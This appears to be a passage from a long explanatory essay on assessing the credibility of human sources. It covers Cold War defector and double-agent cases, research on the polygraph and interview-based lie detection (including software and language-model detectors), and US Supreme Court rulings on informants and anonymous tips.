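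Golitsyn's warning was a poor prediction for the CIA to test, because any later defector who disagreed with him would seem to confirm it. Genuine defectors would also disagree with him sometimes, since he could be wrong and no KGB officer saw the whole service.

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first met the CIA in Geneva in June 1962 and defected in early 1964, a few months after President Kennedy's assassination. He said that he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, the accused assassin, who had once lived in the Soviet Union, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. This was very reassuring if Nosenko was genuine, but the KGB might have sent him to say it, which would have been very alarming.

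Some of what Nosenko said proved accurate. He told the CIA about microphones hidden in the American embassy in Moscow, and in 1964 searchers found more than 40 of them. He also gave information that pointed to a Soviet spy in the British Admiralty. His doubters answered that Golitsyn had already given leads to both, so the KGB would have lost little by letting Nosenko repeat them. That is a good reason to treat the accurate information as only weak evidence of honesty, but not to treat it as evidence of deceit.

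Those who doubted Nosenko found that he had exaggerated his rank and invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow. But a genuine defector who is frightened and wants asylum also has reasons to seem important and to hurry the people who might grant it. If genuine defectors often tell such lies, the lies are only weak evidence that a defector was planted.

The CIA also compared Nosenko's output with that of other officers from the Soviet bloc. A memorandum of 25 March 1964 called his positive intelligence (information about Soviet plans and capabilities rather than about spies) "practically nil" and said this alone cast doubt on whether he was genuine. A later CIA memorandum, which The Black Vault has published, called these statements incorrect. It said three people in the agency's clandestine service had the experience to judge his output, but nobody had asked any of them.

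In April 1964 the CIA confined Nosenko and held him for more than three years without charge or trial, much of that time in a specially built cell. Interrogators tried to make him confess, but he never did. In 1968 a new review by the agency's Office of Security judged him genuine, and the CIA later employed him as a consultant. Tennent Bagley, the officer who had first met him in Geneva, never accepted that verdict.

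Beyond the harm to Nosenko himself, the damage from the affair is hard to measure. *In His Defector He Trusted* presents it as the biggest failure inside Western intelligence during the Cold War. A later CIA study is more cautious, saying that there was no time to examine in depth how the case had affected human-source operations against the Soviet Union, and that the people interviewed disagreed about the effect. The dispute over the case continued long after Nosenko's release. *Remembering Richards J Heuer* records that Heuer, a CIA officer who later became known for his work on analytic methods, feared in 1975 that his position on the case would end his chances of promotion in operations.

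### The Cuban and East German doubles

The CIA trusted false agents in Cuba while part of the agency was looking for false defectors from Moscow. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a Cuban intelligence officer, defected and told the CIA that about four dozen of its Cuban recruits had been working for Havana. Later that year Cuban state television broadcast a documentary about 27 of them that showed their CIA communications and camera equipment. The Washington Free Beacon's *CIA Fooled by Massive Cold War Double-Agent Failure* says the deception lasted 40 years. Reuters' *Fidel Castro, spy master, bedeviled U.S.* (2012) says almost three decades, which must be nearer the truth, because Castro took power only in 1959.

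The Free Beacon was reporting on a journal article by Benjamin Fischer, formerly the CIA's chief historian, who found a similar failure in East Germany. Markus Wolf, the East German spymaster, wrote that by the late 1980s every CIA agent he knew of in the country was working for his side. Two other former East German officers claimed that their service had detected every CIA operation on its territory. They could not have known that, because any operation they had missed would not be in their files. But two former CIA leaders confirmed the failure. Robert Gates, a former director, said that doubles in both countries had duped the agency, and Bobby Ray Inman, a former deputy director, said the problem had lasted more than 20 years.

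Wolf's doubles delivered what he called "carefully selected information and disinformation". The true items would have passed a CIA analyst's checks. Comparing the agents' reports would have helped the CIA no more than it helped the Germans in 1944, because Wolf could make the agents agree. After he identified a CIA officer in West Germany who was recruiting East Germans, he sent doubles for that officer to find. The British had nearly always failed when they tried to tempt German recruiters this way during the war, so the method isn't dependable. But a recruiter who believes he chose the agent himself may ask fewer questions.

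The CIA argued in its defence that even controlled agents had supplied some good intelligence. They surely had, since the deception depended on it. But a reader who doesn't know that an opponent chose the facts can't correct for what the opponent left out.

Fischer's wider claims need some caution. He sued the CIA in 1996, alleging that it had mistreated him for criticising its handling of a spy case. In a letter to The Washington Times, Fischer (2015) called Adolf Tolkachev "a figment of the KGB's creation". Tolkachev, a Moscow engineer whom the CIA counts among its best sources, gave it thousands of pages on Soviet military radar. To invent him, the KGB would have had to give away the kind of weapons secrets that an opponent protects. Fischer's account of Cuba and East Germany is better supported, because it draws on admissions from both sides.

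But he probably overstates the damage in East Germany. He complains that the CIA first learned from cable television in 1989 that the Berlin Wall was opening. Honest agents might not have learned of it sooner, since the border opened that night after an official gave a muddled answer at a press conference.

The damage is easier to trace in the Soviet case. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, helped the KGB identify the CIA's real agents, and from 1986 the KGB supplied agents it controlled. In 1995, the Free Beacon reports, the CIA admitted that it had issued 35 reports based on information from double agents and 60 more based on sources it suspected Moscow controlled. Some of the false information reached three presidents. In 1987 a KGB officer named Aleksandr Zhomov offered to explain how Moscow had caught so many of the CIA's agents, and the CIA paid him an estimated $1 million.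 Fischer believes the KGB sent him to draw attention away from Ames, whom the FBI did not arrest until 1994.

The CIA was too suspicious of some sources and too trusting of others at the same time. Cuba was already running double agents in the 1960s, while Nosenko was in his cell, so a general attitude of suspicion had not protected the agency. The Free Beacon says that from the 1970s many in the CIA dismissed counterintelligence as "sickthink", and the Nosenko affair must have encouraged them, but the agency was already being deceived before then.

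The CIA learned about the Cuban double agents from Aspillaga, a defector from the service that ran them, not from a test question or a checkable task. If it had treated every defector as it treated Nosenko, it would have had to turn Aspillaga away.

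## The polygraph and the credibility interview, 1950s to 2026

A service often has no facts to check a source's story against, but it can still study the source. American agencies have relied mainly on the polygraph, or lie detector, while psychologists have tried to learn more from the interview itself. In the Iraqi cases, al-Haideri reportedly failed a polygraph test, but Source Five passed one despite telling a story that was probably false.

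### How the tests work

A polygraph records breathing, heart rate, blood pressure and the skin's electrical conductivity, which increases with sweat. The examiner attaches the sensors, asks yes-or-no questions and reads the resulting chart. According to *Lie Detection and the Polygraph*, the opening chapter of a US National Research Council review, practitioners believe that these reactions are stronger when a person lies, but do not claim that the instrument detects lies directly. A frightened honest person also sweats, so the examiner has to compare the reaction to each important question with the reaction to something else.

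In the oldest format, the examiner mixes questions about the crime, such as "Did you rob the bank on Friday?", with irrelevant ones, such as "Is today Monday?" Its weakness is that an innocent suspect will also find the questions about the crime more alarming.

The comparison-question test is meant to fix this, and according to *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* it is the format examiners use most worldwide. The examiner first goes through the questions in an interview and tries to convince the examinee that the instrument will detect any lie. Sometimes the examiner asks for a lie about something trivial and then shows that the chart revealed it, though some of these demonstrations are tricks. In the test itself, the examiner asks about the crime ("Did you rob the Mart last night?") and also asks a vague, embarrassing question, such as "Did you ever take something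 that did not belong to you?" Nearly everyone feels uneasy answering no to the second question. The theory is that a robber will react more to the question about the robbery, while an innocent person will react more to the one about petty theft. If the robbery question produces the larger reaction, the examiner usually asks the examinee to explain it and may run the questions again.

The theory therefore assumes that an innocent person worries more about an old theft than about a false accusation of robbery, which is surely untrue of some people.

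The concealed-information test avoids that assumption because it tests memory. In a burglary case, the examiner might ask whether the burglar came in by the front entrance, the kitchen door, the bathroom window, the balcony or a room on the second floor. Someone who knows the answer should react most to the right option. Someone who doesn't know has a one in five chance of reacting most to it by luck, and about a one in 3,000 chance of doing so on five such questions in a row. The examiner has to know the right answers, though, and innocent examinees must not have learned them from the news or earlier questioning.

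This limits the test's use with sources. A defector who describes a secret laboratory is claiming knowledge, not hiding it, so the test cannot show whether the laboratory exists. It might help with a suspected double agent. If a service had learned the cover name of the officer who sent the agent from an intercepted message, it could put that name in a list with four invented ones.

### The review of 2003

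In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, began requiring polygraph tests for about 1,300 employees in sensitive posts, and a year later it added several thousand more. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether the science justified this kind of screening. It found 57 studies it could use to estimate the polygraph's accuracy, all of which concerned specific incidents, mostly mock crimes. Most of the relevant research fell below the standard that US science agencies normally require for funding. The report called the evidence as a whole "scanty and scientifically weak".

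The National Research Council committee measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. This index runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect test. The committee found a median of 0.86 in the laboratory studies, which covered 3,099 examinations, and 0.89 in seven field studies based on police and examiners' files. If the examiner sets the threshold so that the error rate is the same for liars and truthful people, an index of 0.86 means classifying about 78 per cent of each group correctly, not 86 per cent.

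Among studies in which about 10 per cent of truthful people failed the polygraph, the share of liars caught ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. Interpreters also read the charts differently. In one experiment, six experienced interpreters judged the same 30 charts, half of them from innocent people. With the cutoff at the same point on the confidence scale, one interpreter would have accused 27 per cent of the innocent people and another 76 per cent.

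The committee thought that even the median figures were too high for real investigations. Volunteers in a laboratory have little to lose, and field studies tend to miss the test's failures. A guilty suspect who fails may confess under the questioning that follows, and the case then counts as a success, but researchers can't count the error if a guilty suspect passes and nobody ever learns the truth.

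The committee also worried about countermeasures, the physical or mental tricks people use to alter their reactions. Some of these worked in some laboratory conditions. The committee was most concerned about people with a strong incentive and the resources to learn these tricks, which describes an agent trained by a hostile service.

Concealed-information tests did slightly better than comparison-question tests, with a median index of 0.88 against 0.85, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* describes a larger analysis by Ben-Shakhar and Elaad, which covered 80 laboratory studies. The average effect size, which is the gap between two groups' average scores in standard deviations, was large at 1.55. For mock crimes it was 2.1.

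Field results from Japan are less impressive. *The Current and Future Status of the Concealed Information Test* reports data on 38 people who investigators later confirmed had recognised the crucial details. Skin conductance revealed their recognition on 52.5 per cent of the questions and breathing on 38.1 per cent. The full test should do better because examiners combine several measures and questions. The data included no innocent people, so they cannot show how often the test would wrongly identify innocent people as having recognised the details.

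In a 2026 experiment reported in *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, the polygraph examiner correctly classified 15 of 17 guilty participants and 15 of 17 innocent ones. These figures leave out five other participants, whose charts the examiner excluded after finding signs of deep breathing and hand movements in some of the recordings. Two of the five were innocent, so an agency that treated an unusable chart as a sign of guilt would have wrongly suspected them.

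### Ten spies among ten thousand

The meaning of a failed polygraph test depends on the share of tested people who are guilty as well as on the test's accuracy. The National Research Council illustrated this with a hypothetical test that had an accuracy index of 0.90, which is better than the committee expected in practice. It applied the test to 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, and to 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies.

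| Group and threshold | Guilty people who fail | Innocent people who fail | Chance that someone who fails is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspects, threshold that catches 80% | 4,000 | 800 | 83% |
| Employees, threshold that catches 80% | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Employees, threshold that catches 20% | 2 | 39 | 5% |

The test performs the same in the first two rows, failing 80 per cent of the guilty and 16 per cent of the innocent, so a guilty person is five times as likely to fail as an innocent one. Failing raises the odds of guilt from 1:1 to 5:1 for a suspect, but from 1:999 to 5:999 for an employee, and investigators must look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but eight of the ten spies then pass. The exact numbers depend on a simplified statistical model, though any realistic model would give a similar contrast.

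By contrast, when an agency already suspects someone, other evidence has raised the odds of deception before the test begins. Many intelligence sources fall between the two groups. In the earlier example, a new source was 80 per cent likely to be honest. With the 80 per cent threshold, a pass would raise that chance to 94 per cent and a failure would lower it to 44 per cent. These results would be valuable if the test worked as well on trained agents as on untrained volunteers. But if training let controlled sources pass 70 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the chance of honesty only to 83 per cent.

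### Why agencies still use it

Agencies that defend the polygraph point to what people admit during the examination. The US Defense Department told the committee about cases in which security staff had interviewed and investigated people without finding anything important, and the polygraph examination then produced new information. Most of it came from conversation with the examiner rather than from the chart.

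Experiments with fake lie detectors make this plausible. In one, researchers gave students advance information about a classroom test and later asked whether they had received it. Of the 20 students connected to a fake lie detector, 13 admitted it, compared with 1 of the 20 questioned without one. The effect depends on people believing the machine works, so it should be weakest with a professional who knows the research.

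Agencies also say that the test deters spies. The committee heard that Soviet handlers had told John Walker, a US Navy spy whom the FBI caught in 1985, to refuse any promotion that would require a polygraph. If that is true, the test kept him out of some posts, but he still spied from others. The committee found no direct research on deterrence. It accepted that screening probably helped to deter spies and draw out admissions, but said that agencies should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It also warned that a pass could make agencies careless. The CIA's long trust in its Cuban agents illustrates a similar danger.

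Deterrence can also harm a service that depends on volunteers, because an honest official who fears a false result may decide not to come forward.

Congress told the Energy Department to rework its programme in light of the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the screening to ending it. Federal law has sharply restricted employers' use of polygraph tests since 1988, but the national security agencies have kept them.

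The Pentagon has recently used polygraphs to hunt for leaks. Loving (2026) reports in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests* that investigators tested roughly 50 members of the Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that some of the military's highest-ranking officials took tests over leaks about weapons stockpiles. In *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers*, O'Neill (2026), who spent 27 years at the CIA, is wary of the certainty that the tests can appear to give.

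A leak hunt concerns a real event, but it can still resemble screening if most of the people tested are innocent. If exactly one of 50 people had leaked, about eight innocent people would fail the test in the Council's example, and anyone who failed would have about a 9 per cent chance of being the leaker.

### Judging by demeanour

Most interviewers have no polygraph and go by how a person looks and sounds. In 2006 Bond and DePaulo pooled nearly 300 tests of how well people tell truths from lies this way. On average, people were right about 54 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* points out that the result is far too consistent to be chance, so people pick up something. But it is too little to be of much use. Suppose an interviewer is right 54 per cent of the time about both liars and truthful people,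 and a source is 80 per cent likely to be honest. A favourable impression would raise that to 82 per cent. A correct answer to a question for which an opponent had prepared the source would raise it by about as much.

Experience does not seem to help much. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reviews in which professionals who assess credibility were also unreliable but confident in their ability.

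### Interviewing for detail

Interviewers do better when they concentrate on what a person can tell them instead of watching how the person behaves. The cognitive interview began as a way to help cooperative witnesses remember. The interviewer puts the witness at ease and lets them lead the conversation. The witness recalls the scene, including its sounds and their own mood, and then tells the whole story without interruption. The interviewer next asks for the story again, perhaps backwards or from where somebody else was standing, and leaves specific questions until later. In a 2010 meta-analysis, Memon, Meissner and Fraser found that the method produced many more correct details and slightly more errors.

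That makes it a good way to question an honest source, but it was not designed to expose liars. *Verbal Deception and the Model Statement as a Lie Detection Tool* describes an adaptation in which the interviewer compares the first free account with what the person adds afterwards. Truthful people tend to add more, presumably because they have a memory to search. Related methods make the interview mentally harder, for example by asking for the story backwards, in the hope that liars will struggle more. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that put the accuracy of these methods at 71 per cent, against 56 per cent for standard interviews. Researchers still dispute whether lying really takes more effort, and an honest person who is tired may struggle too.

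Psychologists developed criteria-based content analysis to assess children's statements about alleged sexual abuse, and some courts now hear evidence based on it. The interviewer first asks open questions to get a long account. A trained rater then scores the transcript on a list of features that are more common in true accounts, such as rich detail, unexpected complications and spontaneous corrections ("no, it was the Tuesday"). The rater also considers whether something else, such as the person's age or the interviewer's leading questions, could explain the result.

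Loconte and colleagues give an accuracy of about 70 per cent for this and a similar method, which would correspond to an effect size of roughly 1.05. Their main criticism is that many studies were small and tested the scoring rule on the same statements that researchers had used to set it, which makes the rule look more accurate than it is. *Meta-Research Perspectives on Verbal Lie Detection* (Nahari, 2023) raises wider problems with how researchers choose and code such features. The method also has no fixed score that separates truth from lies, so two raters who count the same features may still reach different verdicts.

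Strategic use of evidence requires the interviewer to have evidence that the source doesn't know about. Suppose a defector says he spent all of 1999 in Baghdad, and the service has a record of him crossing the Jordanian border that June. Without mentioning the record, the interviewer asks him to describe the year in his own words, then asks about travel, and then asks whether anyone else ever used his passport, to rule out innocent explanations. He then produces the record and asks the defector to explain it. By this point a liar will often have denied the trip, which an honest person has little reason to do. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, police trainees who had learned the technique judged 85 per cent of mock suspects correctly, compared with 56 per cent for trainees who had not.

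The drawback is that the interviewer needs evidence, which a service often lacks. An honest person can also forget a trip, and a liar who guesses what the service knows can build a story around it.

The verifiability approach needs no evidence in advance. It relies on a dilemma that *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes. Liars want to give plenty of detail because detail sounds honest, but fear that somebody will check it, so they favour details that nobody can check. The interviewer asks for a full account and tells the person to include anything an investigator could verify. A rater then counts the checkable details, such as a named companion, a phone call, a receipt or a place with a security camera.

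*Verbal Lie Detection* reports a meta-analysis of 14 studies in which truthful people gave more checkable details than liars, with an effect size of 0.42. An effect of that size means sorting about 58 per cent of people correctly, which is a weak result for a method that needs a trained rater. The difference was larger when the interviewer explicitly asked for checkable details. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* adds that liars did not give more uncheckable details than truthful people, contrary to part of the original theory.

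A service should learn more from this method by checking details than by counting them. A named colleague may confirm the story, or a receipt may turn out to be false. Counting is also unfair to people from secret workplaces. Even an honest source will have few checkable details if they had to leave their phone at the gate and never learned their colleagues' surnames.

### Software as a lie detector

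Researchers have tried to automate this work for about 25 years. Loconte and colleagues reviewed 289 reports on software that judges whether a written or transcribed statement is true. They pooled results from 3,653 of the models and estimated that they were 74.4 per cent accurate when half the statements were lies, which is close to the best manual methods. Newer techniques had barely helped. Large language models did about one percentage point worse than simple statistical models, perhaps because most researchers had only prompted them rather than training them for the task.

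Even 74 per cent may be too high. Only about one report in eight used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. More than 40 per cent of the reports dealt with fake reviews, and in a popular set of hotel reviews the true ones came from a travel website and the false ones from paid writers. A program can learn to tell the two groups of writers apart without learning anything about lying. Accuracy fell by almost five percentage points on average when researchers tested a model on new data, and in some studies it was no better than chance when the subject changed.

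Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, gave four language models 700 statements from five collections, including court testimony and interviews with students who denied cheating. In half the runs, the models could look up passages from research on one of seven theories of deception. Across 39,200 judgements, the models were right 54.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the human average, and the passages made no difference to accuracy.

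The choice of theory did change how often the models judged statements truthful. Those following the verifiability approach judged only 32 per cent of statements truthful, while those following a theory that people are honest by default judged 88 per cent truthful. An agency could therefore make such a system accept more or fewer statements by changing its instructions, without making it any better at telling liars from honest people. The four models were not the strongest available by late 2026, and the search behind the larger review ended in March 2025, so neither result sets a limit on what AI can do. But a better model would still need statements whose wording differs in some way when the speaker is lying.

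### What changes with defectors and informants

Most experiments compare a true story with an invented one, but sources often mix the two. For *When lies are mostly truthful* (2025), Loconte and Kleinberg asked about 1,000 people to write a true account of an event in their lives and another version that included lies. Some inflated their experience for a job interview, much as Nosenko exaggerated his rank. The participants then marked their lies, which typically made up about a third of the false version. The best model told the two versions apart only 64 per cent of the time.

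Many of the false details came from the writers' own past experiences. A defector could likewise describe the guards and corridors of a plant where he worked and say they were at one he never saw. Criteria-based content analysis would probably give his story a high score, because the memories are real. The interviewer does better to test each claim separately and ask how the source knows it.

Interpreters are a problem for every method that depends on wording, because they may remove the corrections that a rater would count as signs of honesty. An analyst who has only a summary, as the Americans did with Curveball, cannot apply these methods. The research findings are also hard to transfer between languages. About 82 per cent of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review used English statements, and some cues that worked across different subjects in one language failed in another.

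Trauma can make an honest person look deceptive. Someone who has been tortured may avoid parts of their story, remember events out of order or panic when an official questions them. The National Research Council noted that truthful people whom others believe to be guilty can show the same physical reactions as liars. An interviewer can allow breaks and let the person choose where to begin, and should be cautious about drawing conclusions from gaps or changes between accounts.

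Rehearsal can make a false story smooth and consistent. Unexpected questions may help expose it, such as asking a supposed driver to sketch the loading bay. They will not help much if the person has learned the layout.

Rewards are the hardest condition to reproduce. Loconte and Kleinberg paid participants two dollars and told them that a convincing lie might win another £50. A defector may be hoping for asylum, and a paid informant for next month's rent. It isn't clear whether such stakes make lies easier to detect. The National Research Council recognised that fear of getting caught may strengthen a liar's reactions outside the laboratory, but an honest person who could be sent home to prison has just as much reason to be afraid.

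## How courts came to weigh informants and anonymous tips, 1959 to today

A judge deciding whether police may search a house on an informant's word can rarely interview the informant. Police usually want to keep the name secret, and sometimes they don't know it. The judge instead reads an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an officer repeats what the informant said and describes any checks the police made. American courts have argued for decades about what an affidavit must contain. Because judges publish their reasons and disagreements, outsiders can follow these arguments much more easily than those inside an intelligence service.

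The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. To arrest someone or get a search warrant, police need probable cause. For a search, that means a "fair probability" that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. To stop someone briefly for questioning, they need only reasonable suspicion, meaning specific and objective grounds for suspecting that person of a crime. Courts have not put a number on either standard, but both require much less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

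A court can exclude evidence from a trial if police had too little information to justify the search in which they found it. The main cases on informants arose when defendants tried to exclude drugs, a gun or evidence of gambling by arguing that the tip had not justified the search.

### The man on the Chicago train

A paid informant named Hereford told a narcotics agent in Denver that a man called Draper was selling drugs and had gone to Chicago to fetch heroin. Hereford said Draper would come back by train on one of two mornings, wearing a light-coloured raincoat, brown slacks and black shoes, carrying a tan zipper bag and walking "real fast". On the second morning, a man matching that description stepped off the Chicago train and walked quickly towards the exit. The agent arrested him without a warrant and found heroin.

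In *Draper v. United States* (1959), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld an arrest based on an informant's tip. Before the arrest, the agent had confirmed every part of the tip except that Draper was carrying heroin, and the Court thought this gave him reasonable grounds to believe that part too.

Hereford had not explained how he knew this. But a stranger could hardly have guessed the train and the clothes, so he had probably learned of the trip from Draper or somebody close to him. The details are good evidence that Hereford had access, but weaker evidence that he was honest, because a person close enough to know Draper's plans could also have had a reason to frame him. MI5's double agents also passed German checks by giving accurate details. To judge Hereford's honesty, the narcotics agent relied mainly on his record of tips over about six months, which had always proved accurate.

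### How the informant knows, and why to believe them

In *Aguilar v. Texas* (1964), the officers had sworn only that they had "received reliable information from a credible person" that there were drugs in a house. The Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough, and that a judge had to know some of the facts that led the informant to think the drugs were there and the officer to think the informant credible or the information reliable. Lawyers call these two requirements basis of knowledge and veracity. The military letter-and-number grade does not rate basis of knowledge separately.

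The Court also wanted to close a loophole. An officer could not get a warrant just by swearing that he suspected someone. But if he told a colleague, the colleague could then swear to having "reliable information from a credible person", which would make the suspicion look like evidence.

The FBI offered more in its case against William Spinelli, whom it suspected of running an illegal betting business. Agents followed him on five days in August 1965. They saw him cross a bridge from Illinois into St. Louis on four of those days, and once saw him enter a particular apartment. The telephone company confirmed that the apartment had two telephones. A "confidential reliable informant" had told the FBI that Spinelli was taking bets on those two numbers.

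In *Spinelli v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court found the affidavit inadequate. The agent gave no reason for calling the informant reliable, and did not say whether the informant had watched Spinelli at work or placed a bet with him. The Court accepted that a tip could be detailed enough to make up for not explaining how the informant knew, and used Hereford's description of Draper as the benchmark. The tip about Spinelli fell short because the informant could have picked it up from "an offhand remark heard at a neighborhood bar". The FBI's checks showed at most that Spinelli could have used the telephones. The Court gave no weight to the agent's statement that Spinelli was "known" as a gambler, because it only repeated the suspicion the affidavit was meant to support.

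Justice Byron White agreed with the result but doubted how much confirmed details could prove. He imagined an informant who reports gambling equipment in Apartment 607 and then accurately describes Apartment 201. Being right about 201 hardly makes the informant more believable about 607. In his second example, an informant reports drugs in a locked safe in Apartment 300, and the building's manager confirms everything about the apartment except the safe's contents. White doubted that this made the drugs much more likely either, because the informant might have heard about them from somebody unreliable or guessed.

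### The letter about Sue and Lance Gates

On 3 May 1978, police in Bloomingdale, a Chicago suburb, received an anonymous handwritten letter accusing a local couple, Sue and Lance Gates, of living off drug sales. The writer said Sue would drive to Florida that day, leave the car for others to load with drugs, and fly home. Lance would fly down a few days later and drive the car back. The writer also claimed the couple had more than $100,000 worth of drugs in their basement.

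A detective named Mader found their address and learned that an "L. Gates" had booked a flight to West Palm Beach for 5 May. Federal agents watched him take the flight and go to a motel room registered to Susan Gates. At seven the next morning, they saw him and a woman leave in a car with Illinois plates, heading north. Mader described all this in an affidavit and attached a copy of the letter, and a judge issued a warrant. When the couple got home, police found about 350 pounds of marijuana in the car and more drugs in the house.

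The Illinois courts threw out the evidence. The letter was anonymous, so the courts had no basis for judging the writer's honesty, and it did not explain how the writer knew about the drugs. The police had confirmed only innocent activity.

In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision and no longer required that both parts of the test be satisfied separately. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, told judges to look at the "totality of the circumstances". Basis of knowledge and veracity still mattered, but strength in one could make up for weakness in the other. The letter alone would not have justified a search. But the couple's travel plans were unusual, and someone who knew them in advance had probably learned them from the couple or someone they trusted, and might well know about the drugs too.

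Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out in dissent that the writer was wrong about Sue, who left Florida in the car with her husband instead of flying home. Stevens thought the mistake mattered because the predicted journeys would always have left one of them at home, as if to guard something valuable, while the actual trip looked much more ordinary, on a highway that also leads to Disney World. He suspected that the discovery of the drugs had influenced the majority's view of the evidence. Rehnquist replied that the Court had never required informants to be infallible.

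### Fixed tests against flexible ones

Rehnquist argued that strict tests had led lower courts to absurd results. In one Illinois case, an informant with a proven record had seen white powder that an occupant of the building called cocaine. The informant had often seen cocaine before, but the court rejected the warrant because the affidavit did not explain how anyone could tell the powder from sugar or salt. Rehnquist also noted that officers write affidavits in a hurry and that many of the officials who issue warrants are not lawyers. Anonymous tips would seldom pass both parts of the test, although they help police solve crimes that might otherwise go unsolved.

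Justice William Brennan thought that non-lawyers in particular needed a structure to follow. The two requirements set out what police should put in an affidavit and what judges should look for. He accepted that some courts had applied them too technically, but thought the answer was to correct those courts and keep the test. He also denied that the test made anonymous tips useless, since detail and corroboration could satisfy it.

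They disagreed most sharply about whether one strength can offset another weakness. A tip is well founded only if the informant is honest and had a good way of knowing. Suppose an informant is 95 per cent likely to be honest but only 30 per cent likely to have had a good way of knowing. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 29 per cent, and certainty about the informant's honesty would raise it only to 30. A Maryland court had made the same point when it said that a judge could not accept a bare conclusion even from a source with "'credibility' amounting to sainthood".

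Strength in one area can make up for a smaller weakness in the other. An informant who scores 90 per cent for honesty and 60 for knowledge has a 54 per cent chance of being both honest and informed, close to the 56 per cent for one who scores 75 on each. One fact can also improve both scores, as the correct predictions about the Gateses did. Rehnquist's rule therefore makes sense for moderate weaknesses, but a judge who forgets to ask how the informant knew could easily miss a fatal one. Judges can reduce that risk by assessing honesty and knowledge separately before reaching an overall view.

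Several states, including Alaska, Massachusetts, New York, Oregon and Washington, kept the older test under their own constitutions or laws. Rehnquist and Brennan both argued from logic and examples, and neither compared how often searches under each test found what the informant had said they would find.

### What a stranger could have known

The Court applied the flexible approach to a roadside stop in *Alabama v. White* (1990). An anonymous caller told police in Montgomery that Vanessa White would leave a certain apartment building at a particular time in a brown Plymouth station wagon with a broken tail light. The caller said she would drive to a named motel and would have cocaine with her. Officers watched her get into the car, followed her for about four miles along the most direct route, which involved several turns, and stopped her just before the motel.

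The majority called it a close case but upheld the stop. It reasoned that few people know somebody's itinerary in advance, so the caller probably knew White's affairs well. Stevens again dissented, arguing that White might have made the same trip every day, perhaps because she worked at the motel, and that anyone with a grudge who knew her routine could have predicted it. Smith and Jacobs (1996), in *Alabama v. White and Its Progeny*, also questioned the Court's conclusion.

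The caller was only partly right about the drugs. The caller had described about an ounce of cocaine in an attaché case, but when officers opened the case with White's permission, they found marijuana. They later found three milligrams of cocaine in her purse.

In *Florida v. J. L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told Miami police that a young black man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers found a 15-year-old who fitted the description but was doing nothing suspicious. They frisked him and found a gun. According to the Supreme Court's hearing transcript, Florida's lawyer cited White's case as his closest precedent. But this caller had predicted nothing, and anyone who walked past the bus stop could have described the boy. The justices ruled unanimously against the police, holding that a tip must be reliable about the alleged crime as well as about the person's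 identity.

Police can still act without first seeing the crime. Everything the agent confirmed about Draper before the arrest was innocent. But the confirmed facts need some connection to the alleged wrongdoing, so that someone who knew them would be more likely to know about the crime too. A plaid shirt doesn't provide that connection, but a secret travel plan can if the crime depends on the trip.

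### A caller the police might trace

In August 2008 a woman called 911, the American emergency number, and reported that a silver Ford pickup had run her off a Californian highway. She gave its licence number. About 18 minutes after the call, an officer passed the truck 19 miles further south. Officers followed it for five minutes, saw no bad driving and stopped it anyway. They smelled marijuana and found 30 pounds of it. The courts had to decide whether the call had given the officers reasonable suspicion that the driver was drunk.

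Five of the nine justices thought so in *Prado Navarette v. California* (2014). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the woman was necessarily claiming to be an eyewitness, and that her quick report left little time to invent a story. She had also used a system that records calls and helps police trace them, and because making a false report is a crime, a liar "would think twice" before using it. The caller had apparently given her name, but prosecutors never introduced the recording, so the courts treated her as anonymous.

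Justice Antonin Scalia (2014), writing for the four dissenters, answered that anyone who saw the truck could have described it, and that claiming to be an eyewitness does not make a person honest. He added that the chance of being traced deters only callers who know about it, quoting a brief in which defence lawyers argued that what matters is the tipster's "belief in anonymity, not its reality". The traceability argument is still useful if an agency makes clear to callers that they can be traced, but that risk could also deter honest people who fear retaliation.

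Scalia also thought the five minutes of faultless driving counted against the tip. Suppose one in ten drivers who run somebody off the road is drunk, a figure Scalia considered far too high. Suppose also that 70 per cent of drunk drivers would make a visible mistake within five minutes, compared with 10 per cent of sober ones. Seeing no mistake would lower the chance that the driver was drunk from 10 per cent to under 4. Thomas replied that drivers take more care when they see a police car. If only 30 per cent of drunk drivers would make a visible mistake in front of one, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent. A clean check should therefore count less against a tip when a guilty person could more easily hide the signs.

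### More evidence for more intrusive action

Even Scalia agreed that the call justified watching the truck. Investigators can often start with steps that barely affect anyone and use the results to decide whether to go further. Mader did this with the Gates letter. He needed almost no justification to check a driver's licence and a flight booking, and the results gave him a reason to ask for surveillance. What the agents saw supported a warrant. If the letter had been a hoax, he could have stopped before anyone entered the couple's home.

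The possible harm matters as well as the intrusion. In *Florida v. J. L.* the Court refused to relax its reliability rule for anonymous tips about guns, partly because anyone could then have an enemy searched by making a false call. But it did not decide whether police would need equally reliable information when a tip says someone is carrying a bomb.

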